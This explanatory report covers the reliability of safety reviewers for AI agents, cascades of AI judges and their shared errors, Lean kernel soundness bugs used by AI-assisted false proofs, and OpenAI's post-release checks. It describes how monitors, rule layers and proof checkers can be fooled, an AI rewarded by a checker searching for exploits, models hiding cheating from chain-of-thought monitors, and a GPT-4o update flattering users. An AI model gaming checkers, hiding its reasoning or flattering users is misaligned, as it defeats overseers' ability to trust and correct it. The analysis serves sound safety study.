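A person can also review the work later. By default, the classifier blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, so a person should get another chance to check the code before it joins the main project. This review comes at the end and covers what the agent wrote, so it does little about a command that deleted something earlier. *Habituation at the Gate* also reports rising approval rates in this kind of review. Both companies could also audit past approvals, ideally a random sample.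 Codex keeps session transcripts by default, and Anthropic's re-grading shows that a vendor can search past sessions for harmful actions.

A different approach is to give the reviewer better evidence before it decides. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, point out that the same command can be harmless in one project and destructive in another. For example, a standard clean-up command deletes whatever the project's build file lists, which might be temporary files or source code. Their system, Caper, saves a snapshot of the agent's environment, runs the command with the network disconnected, and gives an AI reviewer a short report of what happened. If the reviewer blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot.

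On SABER, a set of 682 tasks in which an ordinary request can lead to harm, 6.7% of Caper's runs ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six existing systems. On a second benchmark, which hides the harmful behaviour inside a tool that the agent has to run, Caper's rate was 7.8%, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for the existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions of those tasks. One of the six systems was auto mode, but it used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so its scores do not measure Anthropic's product.

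Caper makes wrong approvals rarer but no easier to reopen. When its reviewer approves a command, the system discards the snapshot, and the change becomes as permanent as it would have been under any other reviewer. Keeping snapshots for a few days would let a person undo an approved action after discovering the damage, but this would take storage, and restoring a snapshot would erase any later work built on the mistake. It also could not recall data that had already left the machine.

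## Sending a doubtful verdict to a second AI judge

If an AI reviewer gives a confidence level with each verdict, software can accept the confident verdicts and escalate the rest, usually to a slower, more expensive AI that settles them. Engineers call this a cascade. Unlike the denial limits in Codex and Claude Code, it can trigger a second review of approvals as well as rejections.

Most of the evidence comes from studies of AI judges, models that grade other models' output, for instance by choosing the better of two answers. The judgments in these studies have reference answers, so researchers can count the errors among accepted verdicts, which an ordinary review system never rechecks.

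### How the JEV cascade works

JEV, a commercial judge from the company TypeSafe, writes no text. It takes a question, the material to judge and a list of permitted answers, and returns a probability for each answer. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, treat the largest probability as JEV's confidence and use it to decide which cases go to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. For a choice between two answers, A and B, the procedure is:

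1. JEV compares the answers twice, once with A shown first and once with B shown first, because the order can sway a judge.
2. Software averages the two probabilities that A is better. If JEV gives A 0.97 in one order and 0.75 in the other, the average is 0.86.
3. If the average for either answer reaches a threshold, such as 0.9, JEV's choice stands.
4. Otherwise GPT-6 judges the pair without seeing JEV's choice, and its verdict is final.

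JEV costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, and GPT-6 about $12. JEV does well when it can decide from the text alone, but badly when it has to work out the answer itself. On 1,500 pairs from RewardBench, which tests ordinary preferences between chatbot answers, each model was right 92.5% of the time. On 3,000 answers from HaluEval, where the judge checks an answer against supplied evidence, JEV scored 87.3% and GPT-6 88.4%. On JudgeBench, where the judge must pick the correct one of two answers to a hard question in mathematics, coding, logic or expert knowledge, JEV scored 78.6% and GPT-6 93.1%.

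The table shows the cascade's results. The first two rows are simulations from stored verdicts, with a threshold of 0.9. The last two are from live runs on new material.

| Test | Pairs | Escalated | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench | 1,340 | 24.8% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 27% |
| JudgeBench | 270 | 64.8% | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 67% |
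| PPE (correctness of answers) | 400 | 67.8% | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, new answers | 170 | 89.4% | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 91% |

In the two simulations combined, the cascade escalated 31.5% of the pairs, and those pairs contained 85% of JEV's errors, so JEV's doubt helps identify its errors. The cascade stayed close to GPT-6's accuracy throughout, but it saved little money where JEV was weak because most cases still went to GPT-6.

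The threshold has to suit the material. With a different strong judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, the selection rule chose 0.7 from a sample of 96 pairs, only 32 of them from JudgeBench, and the cascade then lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench. For the live tests, Li and colleagues used a stricter rule on 100 labelled pairs from each source. They scored each pair +1 if only the cascade was right, −1 if only GPT-6 was right and 0 otherwise, then picked the most permissive threshold for which

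mean score − 1.645 × (standard deviation / √n) ≥ −0.02

The stricter rule requires reasonable confidence that the cascade loses no more than two points. In resampling tests with about 100 labels, it cut the risk of a larger loss from about 45% to about 5%.

### What a human found in the disputed cases

Benchmark labels can be wrong too, so a member of the research team reviewed items from a set of 990 without seeing the labels or the verdicts. The reviewer judged all 163 items that either JEV or GPT-6 had got wrong according to the labels, plus 20 controls. The two judges disagreed on 69 JudgeBench items. The reviewer sided with GPT-6 on 57 of them and with JEV on one, and could not decide the other 11. On RewardBench, the reviewer sided with GPT-6 on 17 items and with JEV on 5, and could not decide 7.

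The RewardBench result casts some doubt on the cascade's lead over GPT-6 in the table. The two judges were level on that benchmark when scored against its labels, but GPT-6 was three points ahead on the 400-item subset when scored by the adjudicator. Some of the cascade's apparent wins over GPT-6 may be due to bad labels. The cost saving is much better established than any gain in accuracy.

The adjudication also affects how to count shared errors. In the HaluEval part of the subset, both judges contradicted the label on 26 items, but the evidence did not support the label on 24 of those, so most of the apparent shared errors were errors in the benchmark. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general version of this for judges that give numerical scores. Random noise in the reference adds the same amount to every judge's measured error, so it looks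 exactly like an error they all share.

### Errors that never reach the strong judge

In an invented example, a cheap judge gives 1,000 verdicts. Software accepts the 800 most confident, of which 95% are right, and escalates the other 200 to a strong judge, which gets 80% of them right. That leaves 40 errors in each group, so the final verdicts are right 92% of the time. Improving the strong judge's handling of escalated cases can't remove the 40 errors among the accepted verdicts, because those cases never reach it.

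The strong judge might not have caught those 40 errors. Suppose the software also sends it the 800 accepted cases, and it wrongly changes 8 of the 760 correct verdicts. If it corrects 36 of the 40 errors, 12 errors remain and the extra review was worthwhile. If it corrects only 4 and repeats the other 36, 44 errors remain, so the extra review has made the results slightly worse at considerable expense.

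Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, give the general relation:

cascade's accuracy − strong judge's accuracy = share accepted × (cheap judge's accuracy on accepted cases − strong judge's accuracy on them)

The strong judge decides the escalated cases whether it is used alone or in a cascade, so those cases can't make one more accurate than the other. The cascade can do better only by accepting the cheap judge's correct verdicts on cases the strong judge would have got wrong.

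In the JEV study, the strong judge, GPT-6, would have made little difference to the accepted verdicts. Across the three main benchmarks, JEV had a confidence of at least 0.9 on 3,744 items, of which it got 94.7% right and GPT-6 got 94.4% right. On the 2,332 items where JEV's confidence was 1, the two judges were both right or both wrong on all but two. JEV was wrong on about 50 of these items, so GPT-6 could have corrected at most two of the errors, though some of the rest are probably due to bad labels.

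The JudgeBench results are more encouraging. JEV made 7 errors in the 123 pairs the cascade accepted there. The published accuracies imply that GPT-6 got three more of those pairs right than JEV did, so it would have corrected at least three of the seven errors.

Confidence can also be misleading. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, JEV's error rate was 7.9% when the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one, compared with 1.5% when the right answer was more elaborate. On general chatbot responses with no reference text, its confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones no better than chance. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) reports a worse result for four small open models, which expressed the most confidence when they were making things up. A cascade that relied on such statements would escalate accurate answers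 while accepting fabricated ones.

### Three more models, the same mistakes

Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether other models would catch JEV's confident errors. They had JEV and three lower-priced language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) grade the same essays, chatbot replies and dialogues against written criteria, and used human raters' verdicts as the reference. They took JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of material, 84 in all.

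The three models gave JEV's wrong answer in 242 of their 252 verdicts on these cases (96%). Rao and Callison-Burch would have expected about 50% if the errors were independent, based on how often each model gave that answer on comparable cases. The median of the three models' ratings repeated 82 of the 84 errors. When the models read all the criteria at once instead of one at a time, the median repeated all 83 errors that every model had scored. More expensive models from the same three companies did hardly better, giving JEV's wrong answer in 238 of 251 verdicts.

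The language models tended to fail on the same cases as JEV, even though they reason before they answer and JEV returns probabilities without writing any reasoning. Perplexity's Decider, a second judge of JEV's type, did somewhat better, but the language models still repeated its confident errors in 218 of 252 verdicts.

An "error" here is a verdict that differs from that of the human raters, who sometimes disagreed with one another. On the six sets with several raters per item, the raters had split on 62 of the 72 confident errors. They may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. TypeSafe warns that JEV can apply instructions too literally, and other models may do the same. Rao and Callison-Burch say they cannot use their data to separate these explanations from one another or from a bias the models picked up in training.

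Disagreement among raters probably does not fully explain the shared errors. In a separate sample from HealthBench, a set of medical chatbot replies, the physicians had been unanimous on 11 of JEV's 12 most confident errors. The three language models still repeated those 12 errors in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with about 10 expected if they erred independently. If unstated conventions are the cause, another judge reading the same criteria will not help, but writing the conventions down might.

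Repetition on this scale leaves a cascade little room to improve accuracy. With JEV first and the lower-priced models behind it, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the threshold with hindsight. But costs fell by more than half on most sets of material.

Li and colleagues found much less overlap on JudgeBench, where GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors. The 15 errors the two judges shared are still about three times what chance would produce, given that GPT-6 made 24 errors in 350 pairs. The 75 include both doubtful and confident errors, which makes the overlap look smaller than it would among accepted verdicts. The kind of task probably matters too. A better reasoner can work out the correct answer to a JudgeBench question, but more reasoning does not reveal what raters had in mind when they judged how engaging a reply was or scored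 an essay's grammar on a five-point scale.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Researchers measured shared errors before anyone built these cascades. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On some benchmarks, two models that both missed a question gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Goel and colleagues reported that year that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable, which would make strong models less useful as checks on each other.

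Later work expresses the overlap as a number of effective votes. Suppose n judges vote, and let ρ be the average correlation between their errors, from 0 if the errors are independent to 1 if the judges always fail together. The panel is then worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The formula comes from survey sampling, where people from the same household or town tell a pollster less than the same number of strangers would.

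Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven companies. If nine judges are worth two votes, then 1 + 8ρ = 9/2, so the correlation ρ is about 0.44. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.44 on RewardBench, where the panel was worth 1.99 votes. On a test that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was 0.39 and the panel was worth 2.18 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind barely helps, because the number of effective votes can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 2.3 at a correlation of 0.44.

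Agreement among such judges is weaker evidence than it seems. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 sentence pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges had made their errors independently, the figure would have been about 0.02%. A review system that escalates only split votes would leave all of those errors uncorrected.

Choosing judges from different companies helped only a little in Kohli's panel. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data for online shops, found a bigger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within a model family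 and 0.34 across families. Together, its configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

A panel with a low count may or may not be worth running. The *SynthAVE* panel beat every one of its members, but Kohli's roughly matched its best member on one test and did worse on the others. The count also measures the average overlap between pairs of judges, not the chance that every judge fails on the same case. Kohli's models are now at least a generation old, but Rao and Callison-Burch's results with 2026 models suggest that the problem persists.

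Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores from a panel of judges are not enough on their own to identify an error that all the judges share. If every judge scores long answers one point too high, the scores will be identical to those of accurate judges in a world where long answers really are one point better. Telling the two situations apart requires outside information about quality, or an assumption used in its place.

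### Fixed rules fail on different cases

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured overlap among safeguards for AI agents, such as those between a coding agent and a company's database. Yang tested a stack of four AI judges and a layer of 174 fixed rules, each of which checks the text of a proposed action for a pattern. The test set was 560 actions that should be blocked.

Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same 1.1% of actions, but both missed 5.2% (29 actions). The fixed rules alone missed 13.4%. The rules and one of those judges both missed 1.3% (7 actions), close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

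Yang converts these figures into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. For the two judges, that is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3 layers. Across all pairs, if a request for human review counts as a miss, two AI judges were equivalent to roughly 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules plus one judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. If it counts as a catch, the ranges are 1.2 to 1.6 for two judges and 1.8 to 2.1 for the rules plus one judge.

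A layer's performance on its own was a poor guide to what it added to the others. An extra pack of rules for cloud computing reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 86% of the dangerous actions, still caught a few that the judges had missed.

The rules had some advantages in this test. Their developers had tuned them on one of the three collections of actions and patched them after seeing failures in another. On the third, which covers areas the rules were not written for, they missed 52.9%. No attacker was trying to get past them either, and someone who knows the patterns can write a command that matches none. Yang also could not determine how much of the overlap between AI judges comes from some actions being hard to recognise, and the estimates range from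 32% to 62%.

### When another judge has nothing new to read

Mason and Anand offer a theoretical reason why adding more judges may fail. A model might answer a question by describing a 2021 study by a Dr. Yamamoto. The answer reads the same whether the study exists or the model invented it, so a judge that has only the text and lacks the resources to look up the study cannot tell which is the case.

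Now add a second judge who reads only what the first one passes on. Whatever the second judge receives is a function of what the first one had:

O<sub>i+1</sub> = f<sub>i</sub>(O<sub>i</sub>)

where O<sub>i</sub> is everything that judge i can observe. Passing information along can lose distinctions but cannot create them. If the first judge's material is identical in the two cases, the second judge's is too, and so on up the stack. No number of further judges solves the problem.

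The proof assumes that the judges see only text, that each gets its material solely from the judge below, and that checking the doubtful claim takes more resources than any of them has. Mason and Anand explicitly exempt a stack in which the later judge goes back to the original item. The proof therefore doesn't cover the JEV cascade, where GPT-6 reads the original pair of answers, or the marketplace stack, where the third AI reads the listing itself.

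A weaker point does apply to those stacks. Rereading the same text gives the later judge no new facts about the case, so it can do better only by using the text better or by drawing on knowledge the earlier judge lacked. That is often enough. A faulty step in a proof can be found by reading the proof itself, and GPT-6 found many errors of that sort that JEV had overlooked. But a judge can't discover from a product listing that the seller lied about the wiring, however carefully it reasons.

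One solution is to give the later judge information the earlier one did not have, such as the documents behind an answer or the result of a database search. Mason and Anand tried two such additions on 200 questions, half of them designed to provoke fabrication. Without checks, four small models handled 75.8% of the questions correctly. Checking the 30% of answers whose length looked most suspicious raised this to 87.6%. Choosing the answers by the model's uncertainty about each word raised it to 90.2%. However, that signal was misleading for citations, because the models produced invented references with less uncertainty than real ones. Looking up the cited sources instead brought the total to 91.8%. The last gain is small because few of the questions involved citations.

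### What "differently trained" has to mean

A second judge from a different company, with a different price and design, can still repeat the first judge's errors. The language models differed from JEV in all three ways, yet repeated nearly all of its most confident errors on graded writing. Escalation can correct more than the cheap judge's doubtful cases only if the second reviewer is right on a good share of the cases the cheap judge gets confidently wrong and does not reverse many of its correct verdicts.

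Before paying for a second judge, an organisation can measure how often that judge would repeat the first one's errors. It would draw a random sample of accepted verdicts and establish the right answers without relying on either model, for example by running the code or asking specialists. In the invented example, a sample of 400 accepted verdicts should contain about 20 errors. If the strong judge repeats 18 of them, the true repeat rate is probably between 68% and 99%. That estimate is rough, but it is enough to show that lowering the threshold for escalation would waste money. If the strong judge repeats only 4, sending it more cases is likely to be worth the money.

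A second judge can differ from the first in ways other than training. When the answer can be derived, a model that does more reasoning can be different enough, as GPT-6 was on JudgeBench. Fixed rules differ because they match patterns and do not interpret anything, although even separately written programs can share a bug, as some proof checkers have. When the missing fact isn't in the text, the reviewer needs new evidence, and its training matters much less. For the kettle with faulty wiring, a laboratory report would help more than a fourth model reading the same listing.

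## Lean: a final proof checker that was itself wrong

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Leonardo de Moura started it in 2013, and a non-profit, the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), now develops it. In the summer of 2026, several people got Lean's checker to accept proofs of false statements. This happened even though the checker ought to be about as reliable as a final reviewer can be, because it is an ordinary program that applies fixed rules of logic, unlike the AI judges in the last section.

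A Lean user writes a theorem as a formal statement and then writes a proof, often with automated tools that fill in routine steps. Lean turns the result into a fully explicit argument, which a small program called the kernel checks. In Lean, a statement is a type, in the programming sense of a category such as "whole number" or "text", and a proof is an object of that type. The kernel therefore works much like a compiler that rejects a program that adds a number to a name. The tools that help write a proof don't have to be reliable, because the kernel should reject their bad steps. But in ordinary use nothing checks the proof after the kernel, so the kernel is the final reviewer.

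Mathematicians can read a short proof themselves and use the kernel as a second check, but some AI-written proofs are far too long for that. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code, which, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, is more than any human can digest. Most people can judge a proof like this only by the checker's verdict.

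A wrong rejection does little harm here because the author sees it at once and can rewrite the step, but a wrong approval certifies a false theorem. The most serious error is accepting a proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that can never be true. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts one proof of False can be made to accept any theorem. Logicians call this kind of fault a soundness bug.

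### Independent kernels

Lean can export a finished proof as a data file, and anyone can write another program to check it. The main outside checker is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Another, lean4lean, is written in Lean, but part of it is a port of the official kernel, so it can share the kernel's mistakes.

The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website, compares Lean proof checkers. In late November 2026 it listed 36 checkers, including ones written in COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX, and ran them on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. It ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept. The official kernel rejected all 97, as did nanoda and lean4lean. Nine of the 36 accepted at least one, and six of those accepted the same invalid proof. The six are probably not all independent, since two pairs have nearly the same name, which suggests shared code.

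The results are less informative about unknown bugs. Once somebody finds a way to fool a kernel, developers can add it to the tests and fix their programs, so a perfect score mostly shows that a checker handles known tricks.

In March 2026 de Moura argued that a false proof would have to exploit the same bug in every kernel to get past them all. Hindustan Times makes the weaker claim that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be in another. According to slides from a June 2026 Lean talk, disagreement between kernels also exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. If de Moura was right, a bug in any one kernel poses little risk to a user who runs several.

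### The false disproof of July 2026

The first kernel bug of the summer was fairly mild. To exploit it, a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Patrick Hulin found the bug with the help of an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it in Lean 4.32.1 (2026), released on July 22.

Lean's developers recommend a stricter procedure for proofs from people or machines that might cheat. Lean's reference manual gives prize competitions and unaligned AI as examples of when to use it. The procedure relies on a tool called comparator:

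1. Someone trustworthy writes the theorem statement separately from the proof.
2. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which keeps any malicious code in it away from the checker.
3. Comparator exports the proof as data.
4. Outside the sandbox, the official kernel, an external checker or both go through the exported proof, and comparator checks that it proves the original statement.

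Hulin's bug did not affect this procedure, but the next one did.

On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Kumar's disproof passed Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, but it showed nothing about the conjecture.

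Lean's postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces the result to two unrelated bugs. The official kernel didn't examine one part of certain definitions because that part had dropped out of the version it checked. Lean's usual front end would have caught the error, but the disproof sent the definition straight to the kernel. nanoda did examine the missing part, but its older version didn't verify a name in another kind of expression. The disproof put an expression of that kind in the part that the official kernel didn't examine.

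On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it. The developers pushed a fix one hour later and released Lean 4.32.2 (2026) the same day. Jeremy Chen had independently reported the nanoda bug, which was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. The developers advised anyone who has to guard against malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

Kumar believes the two bugs surfaced so close together by coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that AI models had become good enough to find such bugs. Other proof assistants have had them too. The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?*, written in response to the disproof, mentions soundness bugs in Isabelle and many others.

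### The bugs fixed in August

The search continued after July. Lean 4.33.0 (2026), released on August 10, included kernel repairs, five of which the developers classed as soundness fixes. Two of the five bugs, the Collatz bug and a new one, could let a false proof pass comparator if the user ran only the official kernel.

Lean 4.33.1 (2026), released on August 21, fixed several more bugs. One concerned how the kernel decides whether an expression is a statement or ordinary data. Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as interchangeable, which would be unsound for data. When the kernel couldn't tell which it had, it assumed the expression was not a statement instead of reporting an error, and a proof could use that to derive False. nanoda also accepted the bogus proof. The developers believed that lean4lean did not have the bug. The first fix to the official kernel was incomplete because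 another file contained a copy of the faulty test, which had to be fixed separately.

Another bug came from a shortcut meant to save time. The kernel stored which expressions it had found to be equal and inferred further equalities from them, so if a equals b and b equals c, it concluded that a equals c. This inference is valid in mathematics, but the kernel's equality test is deliberately incomplete and sometimes fails to recognise that two expressions are equal. With the shortcut, the result of a test could depend on which tests had run before it, and a carefully built proof could exploit the inconsistency. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the bug using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then produced two different exploits, both of which nanoda caught.

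A third bug was a counter overflow, not an error in the logic. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, the overflow could corrupt the kernel's memory, and an attacker could exploit this to prove False.

| Bug | Official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unexamined part of a definition (July) | Accepted a false proof | Accepted it in an older version with a separate bug | Affected |
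| Statement mistaken for data (August) | Accepted a false proof | Accepted it | Believed unaffected |
| Chained equalities (August) | Accepted a false proof | Rejected it | Not reported |
| Memory corruption (August) | Vulnerable | Unaffected | Not reported |

Lean can also display a misleading result when the kernel's logic is sound. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof with the blue checkmarks that normally indicate success. The cause was a bug in a basic function for cutting up text, which the security firm found while using GPT-5.6 to test a new method of code review. The bug was in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1.

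### Does a false proof need the same bug everywhere?

De Moura's argument is wrong as stated. The Collatz disproof combined different bugs in two kernels, and the August proof used a bug that two separately written kernels shared.

The argument is still partly right, because an attacker can't combine just any two bugs. Each kernel checks the entire proof, so a trick that works on the first kernel will normally fail in the second unless both go wrong at the same place. The July bug made this much easier to arrange than most bugs would, because the official kernel ignored part of a definition altogether. An attacker could put anything there, including whatever the other kernel mishandled.

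The shared bug is probably the more worrying of the two. nanoda's code was written separately, yet it contained the same wrong assumption about an awkward case. All these kernels implement the same intricate rules, and a developer who consults the official kernel to settle an unclear point may copy its mistakes. lean4lean's handling of data types was openly ported from the official kernel, which is why the July bug affected it.

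The best defense of Lean is that people found these bugs and reported them openly, and that nanoda and lean4lean together would probably have caught both false proofs, though neither would have been enough alone. An up-to-date nanoda rejected the Collatz disproof, but lean4lean had the bug. In August, nanoda accepted the false proof, while lean4lean was believed to be safe. That belief is weaker evidence than a test, and this record doesn't include bugs that nobody has published.

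How reassuring this is depends on where the proof comes from. An honest mathematician is very unlikely to write a proof that happens to make three kernels all fail. But an AI that is rewarded when the checker accepts its output is, in effect, searching for anything that passes, and an exploit may be easier to find than a proof. For such a system, any shared weakness matters, however rarely ordinary proofs would trigger it. AI models found this summer's bugs, which shows that such a search is practical.

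### Rechecking stored proofs

When a kernel turns out to be faulty, users can reopen its decisions by running their stored proofs through a corrected kernel or a different one. Unlike in most other review systems, anyone with the file and a computer can do this, without standing, a fee or the author's permission. Rechecking also covers wrong approvals, which in most systems nobody has a reason to complain about.

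Rechecking takes little processor time. By the arena's standardised measure, the official kernel checks Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and theorems on which most Lean mathematics builds, in about 34 minutes. nanoda takes 16 minutes, lean4lean 40, and the fastest checker about one. The arena uses Mathlib as one of its tests and rebuilds its results whenever a checker or test changes, so many programs routinely recheck a copy of the library.

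An exported proof contains everything a checker needs, including the earlier theorems the proof relies on. If one of those theorems fails the check, everything built on it fails too, so the affected results are easy to identify. An insurer that reopens an old claim, by contrast, may have to find lost records or ask a patient to remember what happened.

A second checker can also reject valid proofs, as lean4lean did with 7 of the arena's 150 valid proofs. But when two kernels disagree, developers can find the exact step in dispute and work out which kernel is wrong. A false alarm therefore takes some work to resolve, but it rarely causes a valid theorem to be rejected for good.

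Rechecking still depends on someone doing it and on which checker they use. Anyone who ran the Collatz disproof through the outdated nanoda got a second wrong approval. A new release of Lean also does not withdraw theorems that people have already copied into papers or other projects. The owners of those projects have to update and run the check again.

### Verifying the Riemann hypothesis

The largest test of this system so far began on November 20, 2026, when Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a known family of "trivial" ones, have real part 1/2. The zeta function is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed.

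The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a joint statement in which they expressed "full confidence" that it is correct. They checked for several ways the result could have been wrong.

Dozens of people built the Lean code for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without finding errors, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of the checks, which ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* summarises. All 175,187 modules compiled, and an independent build on a machine with no network connection exactly reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte exported proof. The checkers worked from this inert export, so malicious code in the source files could not have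 interfered with them.

Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the kernel nanoda then accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another, con-leche, in a little over 3. lean4lean accepted every module, but 5 of them only after Sutherland raised the step limit they had hit. The official kernel had accepted each module separately, but its check of the complete export was still running on November 22, a day after the certification.

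Two of the checkers, con-leche and its relative con-ron, each have a formal proof that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, which ordinary testing can't establish. This guards against shared bugs more directly than adding another kernel would, because it covers mistakes nobody has thought of yet. Some trust is still needed, since a program has to check the proof about con-leche too, and if that program is a Lean kernel, the reasoning is partly circular. But con-leche would accept a false theorem only if it had a bug and some kernel had wrongly accepted the proof that it had none.

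The communities also ruled out hidden assumptions. A Lean proof can declare its own axioms, so an author could assume the Riemann hypothesis and then "prove" it in one line. Alpöge's main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Together these checks make an error in the logic extremely unlikely. They were also much more varied than the checks that failed in the summer, when the Collatz disproof had to pass only two kernels, one of them out of date.

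Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof exceedingly likely to be correct but added that no human understood it yet. By November 22 Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, had released a draft to help colleagues follow its methods, according to unwire.hk. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, but its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. On November 22 its website still listed the problem as unsolved.

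### What no kernel checks

A kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what people think it means. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example. The first line redefines "+" for whole numbers as multiplication. The second states that 1 + 0 = 0 and proves it correctly, because 1 × 0 is 0. The example passes the kernel and the usual command-line checks, and Lean still displays the theorem as "1 + 0 = 0". Running more kernels would not help, because the problem is not a kernel bug.

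The comparator procedure blocks this trick because the person who submits the proof does not write the statement, but someone still has to write the statement correctly. Lean's manual notes this in its advice on checking axioms, which is meaningful only to a user who believes that the formal statement is the right one.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement already existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they added it to Mathlib, more than a year before anyone had a proof. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's definition is:

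for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

The condition s ≠ 1 shows how much care such a definition takes. In ordinary mathematics, the zeta function has no value at 1. Functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there, and the definition excludes that point so that the arbitrary value can't affect the hypothesis. A small change elsewhere could have made the theorem far easier to prove, such as covering only zeros up to a certain height, which a computer could check by calculation.

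Two independent comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches the one in Mathlib, but this doesn't show that Mathlib's ζ is really the zeta function. Loeffler and Stoll used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, and that proof would probably have failed if the basic definitions were wrong. Sutherland also checked whether the new proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, since a mistake in the definition would probably show up there as a mismatch.

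People still have to check the theorem's statement, but that means reading a few lines and the definitions behind them instead of 17 million lines of proof. The Riemann hypothesis is close to the best case because its statement is famous, its library definition predates the proof, and hundreds of experts know what it should say. The check is harder for a theorem about newly invented objects, which has none of these advantages, especially if the same AI wrote both the definitions and the proof. A corrected kernel can recheck that proof in minutes, but it can't detect a badly worded statement.

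## OpenAI's later checks on models it had already released

Anyone with the file can recheck a Lean proof, but the approval of a commercial AI model is much harder to recheck because the company that trained the model holds the training records and decides whether to withdraw it. OpenAI has published accounts of two problems it found after release. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, within days because the update flattered users. In May 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally broken one of its own training rules while making several released models. It investigated the damage but does not appear to have withdrawn any of the models.

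### Why OpenAI tries not to grade a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train models such as GPT-5.4 Thinking to reason. The model attempts many tasks, each attempt gets a score, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The score often comes from a grader, another language model that reads the attempt.

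Chains of thought are useful for safety because a model that intends to cheat on a task sometimes writes that down, where a monitor can read it. Grading the chain of thought puts this at risk. If a grader lowers the score because the model wrote that it would fake test results, the model can score better next time by not faking them or by faking them without mentioning it, and training may reinforce either habit. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, describes the chance to monitor models this way as new and fragile.

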